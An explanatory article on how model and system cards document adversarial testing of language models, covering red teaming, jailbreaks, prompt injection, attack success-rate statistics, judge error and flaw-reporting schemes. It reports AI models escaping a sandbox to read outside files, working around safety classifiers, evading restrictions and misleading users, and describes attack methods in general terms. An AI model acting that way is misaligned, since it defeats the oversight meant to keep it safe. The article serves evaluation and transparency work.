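# Updating model cards after adversarial testing of language models

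## Model cards, system cards and adversarial testing

A model card is a document in which a machine learning model's developer states what the model is for, how it performed in tests, and where it fails. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed the format in 2018 and tried it on two models that each did a single task. Companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now publish their own cards, some about 200 pages long. Some of those pages cover adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Red teaming continues after release, and users find failures that testers didn't anticipate, so a card that was accurate at release can become outdated.

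### The original proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, started from missing paperwork. Makers of electronic components ship datasheets with them. Nobody shipped anything comparable with a trained model, and systematic errors came to light only once the model was in use and people had suffered from them. Commercial face recognition, for instance, failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, who then showed with other researchers that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The proposed remedy was a record of one or two pages, released with the model, in nine sections:

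- Model details: developer, date, version, type, licence, and an address for comments.
- Intended use: the main uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, instruments (a type of camera, say) and environments across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: the measures of performance, the decision thresholds, and the method for estimating uncertainty.
- Evaluation data: the test sets and the reasons for choosing them.
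- Training data: the same detail where possible, or a bare minimum where the data are proprietary.
- Quantitative analyses: results for each factor, and for combinations of factors.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms, and the steps the developer took against them.
- Caveats and recommendations: whatever is left over, including further tests that the results call for.

The quantitative section was the most important part. One of the two worked examples was a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its false discovery rate (the share of its "smiling" predictions that were wrong) was much higher for older men than for other groups, and it missed a larger share of real smiles among men as a whole than among women. A single accuracy figure would not have shown either problem.

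The other example was a classifier from Perspective API, a service that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some of its users had already noticed. The team reworked the model, and the example card compares the results for versions 1 and 5. Mitchell and colleagues concluded in their original proposal that a card needs an update with each new release. They also wanted the version number on the card so that readers could match known bugs to the right version.

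### Where language models strain the design

To fill in the nine sections, a developer has to be able to say in advance what the model does. A smile detector gives one of two answers, each right or wrong against a label, and four error rates cover the ways it can go wrong. A language model returns free text on almost any subject, so nobody can list all its uses, and a person or, often, a second model has to grade every output. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a family of three models, OpenAI scores answers to hostile prompts by whether they would meaningfully help someone do harm. OpenAI adds that when an attacker can make many attempts, both the model and the grader have to withstand the attacks.

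Fixed test sets are a bigger problem. They measure a model's error rate on inputs like the ones in the set. Mitchell and colleagues advised including hard cases, but an attacker keeps changing tactics until one input works. A model can therefore score well on every test in its card and still fail against a persistent amateur.

The 2018 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting* says that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty. It lists "adversarial testing", outside audits and user feedback as separate tools to use alongside the card. Developers of language models have since put the results of adversarial testing into the card itself.

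### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red teaming is the general activity of trying to make a system do something it isn't meant to do. For example, if a museum sets up a chatbot to answer questions about its collection, staff who spend an afternoon before opening day trying to get it to review restaurants are red teaming it.

One attack that such testers try is the jailbreak, which OpenAI defines as an adversarial prompt meant to get around a model's training to refuse, and so to obtain harmful help. As a harmless example, if a developer has trained a model never to give away the endings of detective novels, the model might refuse to tell a reader the murderer's name, but reveal it when the reader asks for a bedtime story in which a retired inspector reminisces about the case.

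In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task, such as a web page or the output of a search tool. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a pancake recipe, but the page contains a line in white type telling any AI to praise a particular brand of syrup, and the summary praises it. The user is the victim of this attack, rather than the attacker as in a jailbreak. Developers do not always keep to this distinction. OpenAI also tests "direct prompt injection", in which a user tries to override rules set by a higher-priority message, such as the system message.

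Red teaming and measurement are different tasks, though cards tend to report them close together. Red teamers look for new attacks, and those that work can then become part of a repeatable test. For example, the multi-turn jailbreaks that OpenAI ran against GPT-5.6 came from internal red-teaming exercises. The search for attacks is increasingly automated. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across many requests. It also trained a separate model, GPT-Red, to discover new attack strategies by playing against defenders.

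### From model card to system card

Whether an attack succeeds depends on both the language model and its safeguards, which are protections outside the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. OpenAI ran its jailbreak test on the model without the full set of production safeguards, and it notes that the additional layers make a real attack much harder. To judge whether an attack would succeed against the product, a reader needs to know about those layers as well as the test score.

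A system card is a model card that covers the deployed system, including the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why that broader coverage is needed. The two products have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is offered to vetted users. A card for the weights alone could not distinguish the two, so each section has to specify which configuration the testers used. The card still describes Mythos 5.1 inconsistently, since the summary says it has "more permissive safeguards" and a later passage on evaluation methods says it has none.

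Little is documented about the early history of the term "system card". Hugging Face's *Appendix* to its 2022 guidebook on model cards lists a "DALL-E 2 Preview System Card", for OpenAI's image generator, beside model cards for the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. The two terms have been used loosely since then. In February 2026, the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 recorded a correction from "model card" to "system card", but four days later it referred to "the Opus 4.5 model card". Anthropic's website also lists its system cards under the heading "Model cards". OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the front page of the Deployment Safety Hub where the company publishes its cards, has a "model card" for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse and "system cards" for its chat and image products. That split at least fits the definitions, since a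 classifier with one task is close to the kind of model that model cards were meant for in 2018.

A system card also differs from a risk report. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company issues a system card with each model release, while a Risk Report covers all of its models and appears on its own schedule.

### What a 2026 card contains

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, opens with a four-page summary. The main chapters follow.

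| Chapter | First page | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 11 | Training data, usage policy, how the evaluations and external testing work |
| RSP evaluations | 14 | Tests against the catastrophic-risk thresholds of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: chemical and biological weapons, autonomy |
| Cyber | 45 | Hacking ability, and how well the safeguards hold up |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 59 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias |
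| Agentic safety | 77 | Malicious use of agents, prompt injection |
| Alignment assessment | 90 | Deception, honesty, evasion of oversight, reports from pilot use |
| Model welfare assessment | 139 | The model's apparent preferences and distress |
| Capabilities | 166 | Performance on coding, science, professional and other tasks |

The proportions of this system card differ greatly from those of the original nine sections. The closest equivalent to the group-by-group analysis that filled most of the smile detector's card is about seven pages on bias and integrity. The introduction covers intended use briefly and refers readers to a separate Usage Policy for prohibited and high-risk uses. Results of attacks are spread across several chapters. Those on the robustness of the cyber safeguards are in one chapter, those on multi-turn conversations with harmful requests are in the next, and those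 from external red teaming for prompt injection are in the one after that. A single new weakness could plausibly call for edits to more than one of these chapters and to the summary.

OpenAI's cards have a similar core. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update published on the Deployment Safety Hub on 7 October, is a set of linked web pages with a PDF version. It has pages on challenging prompts, including a separate one for users under 18. The robustness pages cover jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection, and the health pages include a mental-health test with simulated adversarial users. The hallucinations section has a page on cases that users had flagged. The alignment section has pages on whether the models obey restrictions and whether they mislead users, for example when a search tool is broken.

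The failures in these documents can be specific. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when tested as an agent without the additional production safeguards, the model had the highest rate of helping with legitimate security tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests of the models compared.

Not every developer writes at this length. Google's *Explore a model card* describes four broad categories of content (summary, usage and limitations, implementation, and evaluation) and places red teaming under evaluation, "where relevant". A card's length is a poor guide to how much it discloses. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the newsletter author thezvi contrasted Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro with a 150-page card from Anthropic, and complained that both developers mentioned tests without sharing the results.

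### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

People from different professions use different words when they report AI failures. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a proposed common reporting system, includes a table defining four of these words. "Flaw", the broadest, means conditions or behaviours that "allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone meant harm and whether or not harm has occurred. An "incident" is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" share a core definition, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability" when they deal with threats to software.

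For a model card, the relevant policy is the developer's stated intent and scope: what the model is for, what it is not for, and its declared limits. A flaw is then behaviour outside that intent and scope. The smile detector's card ruled out emotion detection, so its failure to recognise sadness is not a flaw. Its tendency to detect smiles wrongly on older men's faces is a better candidate.

An event described in the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card illustrates these terms. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it was running, and read files outside it. The weakness was a vulnerability, and the model's readiness to exploit it was a flaw. A safety engineer would call the combination of the two a hazard. The reading of the files was an incident, which Anthropic rated low in severity and reported "for transparency".

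### When a finding reaches the card

A finding is a documented result of adversarial testing, before anyone has decided how it affects the card. Findings made before release are the easiest to include because the developer is still writing the card. Most of this testing happens inside the company, but outsiders contribute. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 to examine its capacity for AI research. This was a capability evaluation rather than an attack, but it shows how an outside result can be added to a card. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which was published in the card on release day.

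Testing after release produces findings when the card is already public. OpenAI committed to continuous automated red teaming of GPT-5.6 during deployment, and to reproducing, mitigating and retesting reported jailbreaks. It published the card on 9 July 2026 and added a dated passage on 3 August about how well the models resisted GPT-Red. Such additions depend on the developer being willing to revise a published card. OpenAI previously used a different arrangement. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the company launched a Safety Evaluations Hub for metrics "on an ongoing basis", while system cards covered metrics at launch.

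Reports from real use often take longest to reach a model card, and many appear only in the card of a later model. OpenAI built the challenging-prompt tests in its GPT-5.6 card around conversations in which its existing models had responded poorly. It also had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in past conversations with GPT-5.5, then counted the violations to forecast about 8.6 breaches of its harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. Incidents can also affect a later model's card. In July 2026 Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it assessed the risk as low and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Findings from pilot use can appear sooner because a company's staff work with a model before the public does. Anthropic monitored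 internal use of Mythos 5.1 and could report in the first edition of the card that the model had, in rare cases, worked around safety classifiers.

Findings from tests and reports go through the same steps. Someone at the developer judges whether the finding shows a flaw that belongs in the card. If it does, an author writes an entry describing the failure and anything the developer has done about it, and the developer publishes the revised card. Readers then use the card to make decisions, such as whether to build a product on the model.

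## What a red-team result must state to be usable

Before anyone can decide whether a finding belongs in a model card, the testers have to describe it in enough detail for someone who wasn't there to interpret it. If the museum's staff report only that they got the chatbot to review restaurants, the developer can't tell whether this took one attempt or five hundred, or whether a filter for off-topic answers was on. A usable report might state that two guides with no technical training made 40 attempts in an afternoon on the version of 3 March, with the filter on. It might add that the head of visitor services read all 40 answers and found that three reviewed a named restaurant.

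The longer report covers five things:

- **Behaviour:** what the model should not have done, described precisely enough to recognise it.
- **Configuration:** the snapshot (one fixed version of the model, with its own identifier), the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), and which safeguards were on.
- **Testers:** their access to the system, their skill and their time.
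- **Attempts:** how many there were, and what counted as one.
- **Judge:** the person or program that decided which attempts succeeded, and the rule applied.

### How the set-up changes the result

A developer can state in one sentence whether safeguards were on during testing. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI writes that it ran its evaluations "on the base model, without system-level safeguards", to check the model's underlying behaviour. As with the GPT-5.6 jailbreak test, those results probably understate the full product's defences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) points out that testing only with safeguards on can instead make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak.

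The snapshot matters because models change after launch. In the same card, OpenAI notes that its scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores at launch. Two cards can therefore give different scores under the same model name and both be correct.

The testers' methods can matter more than either. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) describes a test that the company, which sells red-teaming tools, began within half an hour of the model's release. Baseline attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time, single-message jailbreaks 61.0%, and jailbreaks spread over several messages 78.5%. Promptfoo has a commercial interest in alarming numbers, but all three rates come from its test of one model, and a model card that gave any of them without the method would mislead readers. If the set-up changes when testers repeat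 a test after a fix, nobody can tell whether the fix or the new set-up changed the rate.

### Attack success rate and its arithmetic

Testers usually summarize red-team results with the attack success rate, which is the number of attempts judged successful divided by the number of attempts. But they don't all count attempts the same way. Suppose a team rewords each of ten harmful requests a hundred times and gets exactly one success per request. The attack success rate is 1% if each rewording counts as an attempt, but 100% if each request does.

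If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so 300 failures put the 95% upper bound on the success rate near 1%. A developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

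Attackers can retry, so even a 1% success rate per attempt matters. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 1% and k at 100, that is about 63%. Finding no successes in 300 attempts is therefore compatible with a model that would probably fail against an attacker who makes 100 attempts.

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true of attacks. Three hundred rewordings of one bad idea may be little more informative than a single attempt, in which case the upper bound of 1% is far too low. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts are more likely to succeed and the 63% is also too low. The 63% can also be too high, because an average rate of 1% might mean that every request has a 1% chance of working, or that one request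 in a hundred always works and the others never do. In the second case, repeating a randomly chosen request a hundred times still succeeds only 1% of the time. Testers can avoid relying on the formula by measuring the success rate directly at, for example, 1, 10 and 100 attempts per request.

Once a developer has trained a model against a fixed set of attacks, or similar ones, a low success rate on that set mainly shows that the training worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an example involving GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. A technique called Fake Chain-of-Thought succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to improve the newer model's defences. This is a real improvement against a known technique, but weak evidence that the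 model would resist a new one.

Fixed sets are still useful for checking whether a new version has got worse at something, but model cards need to keep them separate from tests in which the attacker adapts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for "static" and multi-turn jailbreak evaluations, so readers can at least see that both exist.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

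For large tests, the judge is usually a program, and programs make mistakes in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it catches. Its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly labels as failures. If the judge reports a success rate of q, the estimate of the true rate is:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the reported success rate is 6% and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, the formula gives a corrected rate of 0.03 / 0.87, or about 3.4%. In a test of 1,000 attempts, that would mean about 34 real successes and 966 failures. The judge would catch about 31 of the successes and wrongly count about 29 of the failures as successes, so nearly half of the 60 reported successes would be mistakes.

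When few attacks succeed, specificity matters most, because there are many failed attacks that could be mislabeled as successes. If the specificity in the example were 0.95 instead of 0.97, the estimate would fall from 3.4% to 1.2%. A developer who wants to use the correction therefore needs people to label many responses, enough to estimate the specificity to within about a percentage point.

### What counts as a successful attack

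The formula assumes that the judge's grades can be compared with correct ones. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much results depend on the judge by keeping the models' responses fixed and changing only who graded them.

The study used all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public dataset, to test two attacks on two older open-weight models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One attack, GCG, automatically searches for a string of text to add to the request. The other, refusal-direction ablation, alters the model's internal workings to suppress refusals, so it requires access to the weights. Eight judges then graded the 2,080 responses: a check for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four prompts. As a reference, the first author labelled the 1,040 GCG responses by hand, using a guideline fixed beforehand.

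Human labelers marked 48 of the GCG responses (4.6%) as successes. All eight judges rejected 918 of the responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. The table shows how the error counts of four judges differed, and its last column gives the success rates that result from those counts.

| Judge | Real successes missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Resulting success rate |
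|---|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation missed nearly three-quarters of the successes, but its rate was still the closest of the four to the human rate because its false alarms happened to offset the misses. Many of the false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

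The choice of judge could also reverse a comparison between models. GCG's success rate was 4.2% on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3 according to human labels, a difference well within chance. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama-3 look safer, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look more vulnerable. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a paper or model card that used a single judge could have reported either result.

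Correcting for judge error with the classifier's overall sensitivity and specificity would have widened the false gap in the HarmBench comparison, giving 6.9% for Llama-2 and 2.4% for Llama-3. The classifier missed 5 of the 22 successes against Llama-2 and 16 of the 26 against Llama-3, mostly because it didn't count answers to misinformation requests, such as fake reviews. The correction works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models, which a developer has to check with labelled samples from each.

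Even the cutoff can change the result. One of the GPT-4o prompts used a harm scale from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Some of the disagreement reflects different ideas of success. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o prompts treated it as parody. The human guideline used different criteria for different requests. For weapons or hacking, a set of steps counted as a success even if the steps wouldn't work, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm. A different guideline would also be defensible and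 would produce a different success rate.

One person did the study's labelling, all the requests were in English and from one dataset, and both models are far behind those of 2026, so the rates don't carry over to current products. The ranking of the two attacks depended less on the choice of judge than the comparison between models did. All eight judges found refusal-direction ablation far more effective than GCG, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. Judges are most likely to mislead when the true rates are low and close together, as they usually are when a developer compares two well-defended models.

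Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of those papers are academic, and company cards can give clearer definitions. In its card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, OpenAI defined a successful jailbreak for violence and self-harm as a response that scored 0.8 or more on its moderation tool. Of the judges in the 2026 comparison, OpenAI Moderation agreed least with the human labels, but 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests, which it doesn't cover. It is better suited to violence and self-harm. Readers can make that argument only because the card names the tool, the cutoff and the types of harm.

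Wan and colleagues recommend that testers describe their criterion for success, check the judge against a small labelled sample, and report the judge's version, prompt and cutoff. They suggest using more than one judge when comparing models or attacks.

### What three reporting schemes ask for

Researchers have proposed several standard lists of what to disclose about an evaluation. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist drawn up with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological capability and treats red teaming as a separate method with overlapping concerns. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a list that covers the circumstances of any evaluation, including red teaming. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 68 papers to propose short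 summaries of a general-purpose model's test results. This scheme is different from the similarly named Evaluation Cards.

| Item | STREAM | Audit Cards | EvalCards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Capability and threat; results that would confirm or rule out concern; a sample question and response | Scope, goal and type of evaluation | Capability or safety feature, with its benchmark |
| Configuration | Exact model version; mitigations active during the test | Model alone or with surrounding software; safeguards on or off | Prompting method, languages, types of input and output |
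| Testers | Techniques used to draw out the model's abilities | Expertise, background, selection, pay, access, time, computing power | Name of any outside evaluator |
| Attempts | Number of test items and runs, with uncertainty | Left to existing guidance for each method | No separate field |
| Judge | Who or what graded, how, and whether graders agreed | How to interpret the scores | Metric |
| Later changes | What would falsify the conclusion; disagreements over it | When the result becomes obsolete; plans to repeat the test; contact for corrections | How to challenge a claim, and which team must respond |

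Of the three lists, STREAM has the best questions about counting and grading for a jailbreak test, and Audit Cards have the best ones about the testers. EvalCards add the languages tested, which are easy to forget. A developer may advertise dozens of languages but have tested attacks in only one. None of the lists has a specific entry for how the success rate changes with the attacker's budget, so a combined list for red teaming would need to add one.

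The last row matters when people keep reading a card after the model has changed. Staufer and colleagues mention substantial fine-tuning, new system components and a new deployment setting among the things that could make a result obsolete. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that each finding from an outside audit state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply.

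Published reports have tended to give the least information about the testers. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a minimum and 2 for full reporting. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which includes how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Twelve reports gave some detail of the evaluators' expertise, and three gave their background. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests, and today's cards are often much longer, so the figures are more useful for deciding what to look for than for judging current practice.

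Dhar and colleagues filled in sample EvalCards for three models using published information. Every safety field for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, reads "N.A". The card for OLMo 2, another open model, gives one safety score, 80.6, with no metric. Readers can easily see that information is missing, but "N.A" could mean either that nobody ran a test or that nobody published the result.

### Reading the GPT-6 prompt-injection scores

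The prompt-injection results in OpenAI's October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna show why the details matter. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 鲍 reports them as robustness scores.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy: does the model put higher-priority instructions first? | 99.99% | 99.79% |
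| Indirect prompt injection: does it resist instructions planted in material it reads? | 97.13% | 95.80% |

This paragraph covers the scores as the press reported them, and the original may contain details that the news article leaves out. The article describes the behaviour in general terms but doesn't give the content of the planted instructions. Praising a product and forwarding someone's passwords would both count as failures, though the second could do far more harm.

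The article names the models but doesn't give the snapshot, system prompt or active safeguards for these tests. It gives more detail about another test in the update, which measured how often the models got around restrictions despite a warning. 鲍 reports that GPT-6 Sol did so 28% of the time and GPT-6 Luna 15.9%, with the models running at maximum reasoning effort and without system-level controls. Readers can tell from these settings that the rates may not apply to the full product.

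The number of attempts is missing too, and it affects how confident readers can be that Sol is more robust than Luna. If the scores are simple shares of tests passed, 97.13% could come from as few as 174 tests with five failures. The 95% interval for Sol's failure rate would then run from about 1.2% to 6.5%, which includes Luna's 4.20%. With 10,000 tests, it would run from 2.6% to 3.2%, and Sol's lead would be hard to attribute to chance. The 99.99% score is easier to interpret, since a simple share that rounds to it needs more than 6,600 tests.

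The judge's errors could account for much of the result or none of it. Sol's failure rate on indirect injection was 2.87%, and a judge that wrongly flagged 3% of safe outputs would report about that rate for a model that never failed. This isn't a problem for injections whose success a program can check, such as one that tries to make an agent send a forbidden email. For others, such as one meant to bias a summary, someone has to decide how much bias counts as a failure.

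According to 鲍, OpenAI said that the tests used GPT-Red, its method for strengthening models through adversarial training. If the training and test attacks came from the same source, the scores probably overstate the models' robustness, because the models had already trained on similar attacks. An outside team with new techniques would be a better check. Even a perfectly measured attack success rate wouldn't be the chance of a real breach. As TechRepublic notes about the GPT-5.6 results, the percentages count successful attacks in OpenAI's own test environments, whereas real attackers choose their targets and the number of tries. At 2.87% per attempt, 24 independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

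The update's multi-turn jailbreak results are more useful than a single percentage because they compare models at different attack budgets, which shows whether an advantage holds when attackers persist. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget OpenAI tested.

### The cost of saying more

One objection to all this is that developers don't have time for it. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with many teams under pressure. They propose a three-page template, which they think could save effort by settling in advance what to include. Dhar and colleagues want reports to be "easy to write", with no compulsory tests that need a lot of computing power, and suggest that software could draft some fields for the developer to review.

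Those replies are convincing for most of the list. The testers already know which snapshot they attacked, which safeguards were on and how many attempts they made, so writing these down takes minutes. Checking the judge takes more work, because people have to read and label responses, and some responses need an expert. A developer with little time could reasonably check the judge only for results that affect a decision.

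The more serious objection to full disclosure is that it can give away the test. An attacker could copy a published jailbreak, and published test questions can end up in later models' training data, which would make those models' scores meaningless. Full disclosure can also expose legitimate trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details of safety and security should stay confidential and conclude that publication alone can't create justified trust in the most capable systems.

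The proposed solutions all limit who sees the details. Staufer and colleagues suggest redaction. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Brundage and colleagues favour independent auditors with secure access, who would publish a summary and send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes.

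All of these arrangements except redaction require the public to trust the outside body, so readers need to know who it is, what it saw and who paid it. These facts scored lowest in Staufer and colleagues' review. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, which seems the least that readers should expect when they can't see the evidence.

Secrecy is a much better reason for withholding some details than others. Publishing the text of a working jailbreak is dangerous, and publishing a detailed account of the method may be too. The number of attempts, the model snapshot, the state of the safeguards and the judge's error rate give an attacker very little help, and nobody else can interpret the result without them.

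## How a reported failure is judged to need a change in the card

A well-documented red-team result can still leave the card unchanged. It may never reach the people who maintain the card, or they may read it and decide that it describes an ordinary mistake. Reporting is harder for outsiders, who have to find the right form and then persuade people they don't know that a published document is wrong, than for testers inside the company, who can at least ask a colleague whom to tell.

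### How outside reports arrive

Before they built FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ran some of them, and most of the others belonged to security bodies and public databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and asked security researchers among them to file trial reports on real flaws they had already found.

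The team identified five problems. Many researchers didn't know that the reporting channels existed, or which one applied to their case. The channels also accept different things. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories, and its programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses accepts only three. Forms range from 7 fields, on OpenAI's page at the bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. But they often fail to collect the information the recipient needs. Developers seldom pass reports on to anyone else. Few forms explain what to do about sexual images of children, where submitting the evidence may itself be a crime.

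Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version, and how the reporter accessed it. They also need the reporter's location, because laws differ between places. Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and people use it on Anthropic's website, through its API, or inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave an open text box for the rest. A developer who doesn't know the version and access route may try to reproduce the failure on the wrong version, or with a filter that wasn't in place for the reporter, and conclude that there is nothing to fix.

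A single jailbreak can work on several companies' models. Whoever discovers one has had to fill in a separate form for each company, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. FLARE-AI replaces those forms with one, which has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it with bad intent, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise the reporter lists the affected systems, and the software puts the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests recipients, which might be three developers, a public incident database, and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities. The reporter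 chooses among them, and FLARE-AI can convert the report into the format each one uses. Developers get the full technical details, while incident databases get only the public information.

There are no figures yet on whether this produces more reports or faster fixes, and most of the experts came from North America and Europe. Even if it works, developers who receive the same details may reach different decisions because each compares them with a different card.

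### What the report is compared with

In software security, a vulnerability in any product is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that this definition doesn't transfer well to machine learning. Models make mistakes even when they work as designed, and many complaints about them, such as bias, are not about security in this sense.

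For example, the vendor of a spam filter expects it to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and a report of thousands may lead only to some new training data. A report that describes an easy way to get messages past the filter is much more useful, because the vendor may have to change how the filter works.

Cattell and colleagues proposed judging each finding against the developer's statement of intent and scope, which should include how well the developer expects the system to perform. One of their sample statements, for a malware detector, gives a false positive rate of 0.001 and a false negative rate of 0.1 for any customer with more than 100 devices. If a customer of that size finds that the detector misses one malicious file in ten, the result matches the card, but a miss rate of three in ten would be a flaw.

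A failure can't violate a model card that lists the model's properties but omits its intent and scope. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) argues that language models with such cards "cannot be flawed". It asks whether a company could rely on WildGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content, to replace the human moderators of an English-language social network in South Africa. WildGuard's benchmark scores don't answer that. If the company tried it and the results were terrible, the failure wouldn't contradict any statement in the documentation.

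Cattell and colleagues propose a procedure called coordinated flaw disclosure. A reporter submits sample inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an explanation of how they contradict the card. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the reported behavior is within scope and violates the stated intent. It may also reject the report if the reporter seems to have picked unrepresentative samples. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data without publishing it. The appeal matters most for models that only the vendor can inspect, because the vendor would otherwise be the sole judge of complaints about its own product.

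### The trial at DEF CON

The closest thing to a direct test of this procedure was Generative Red Team 2, an event hosted by the volunteer-run AI Village at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, in August 2024. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with WildGuard as its filter. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants produced 200 flaw reports in two days, and that the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. An on-site "vendor panel" of staff from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, decided which reports justified changing OLMo's documentation. Several panel members co-wrote the paper, so it is an insiders' account.

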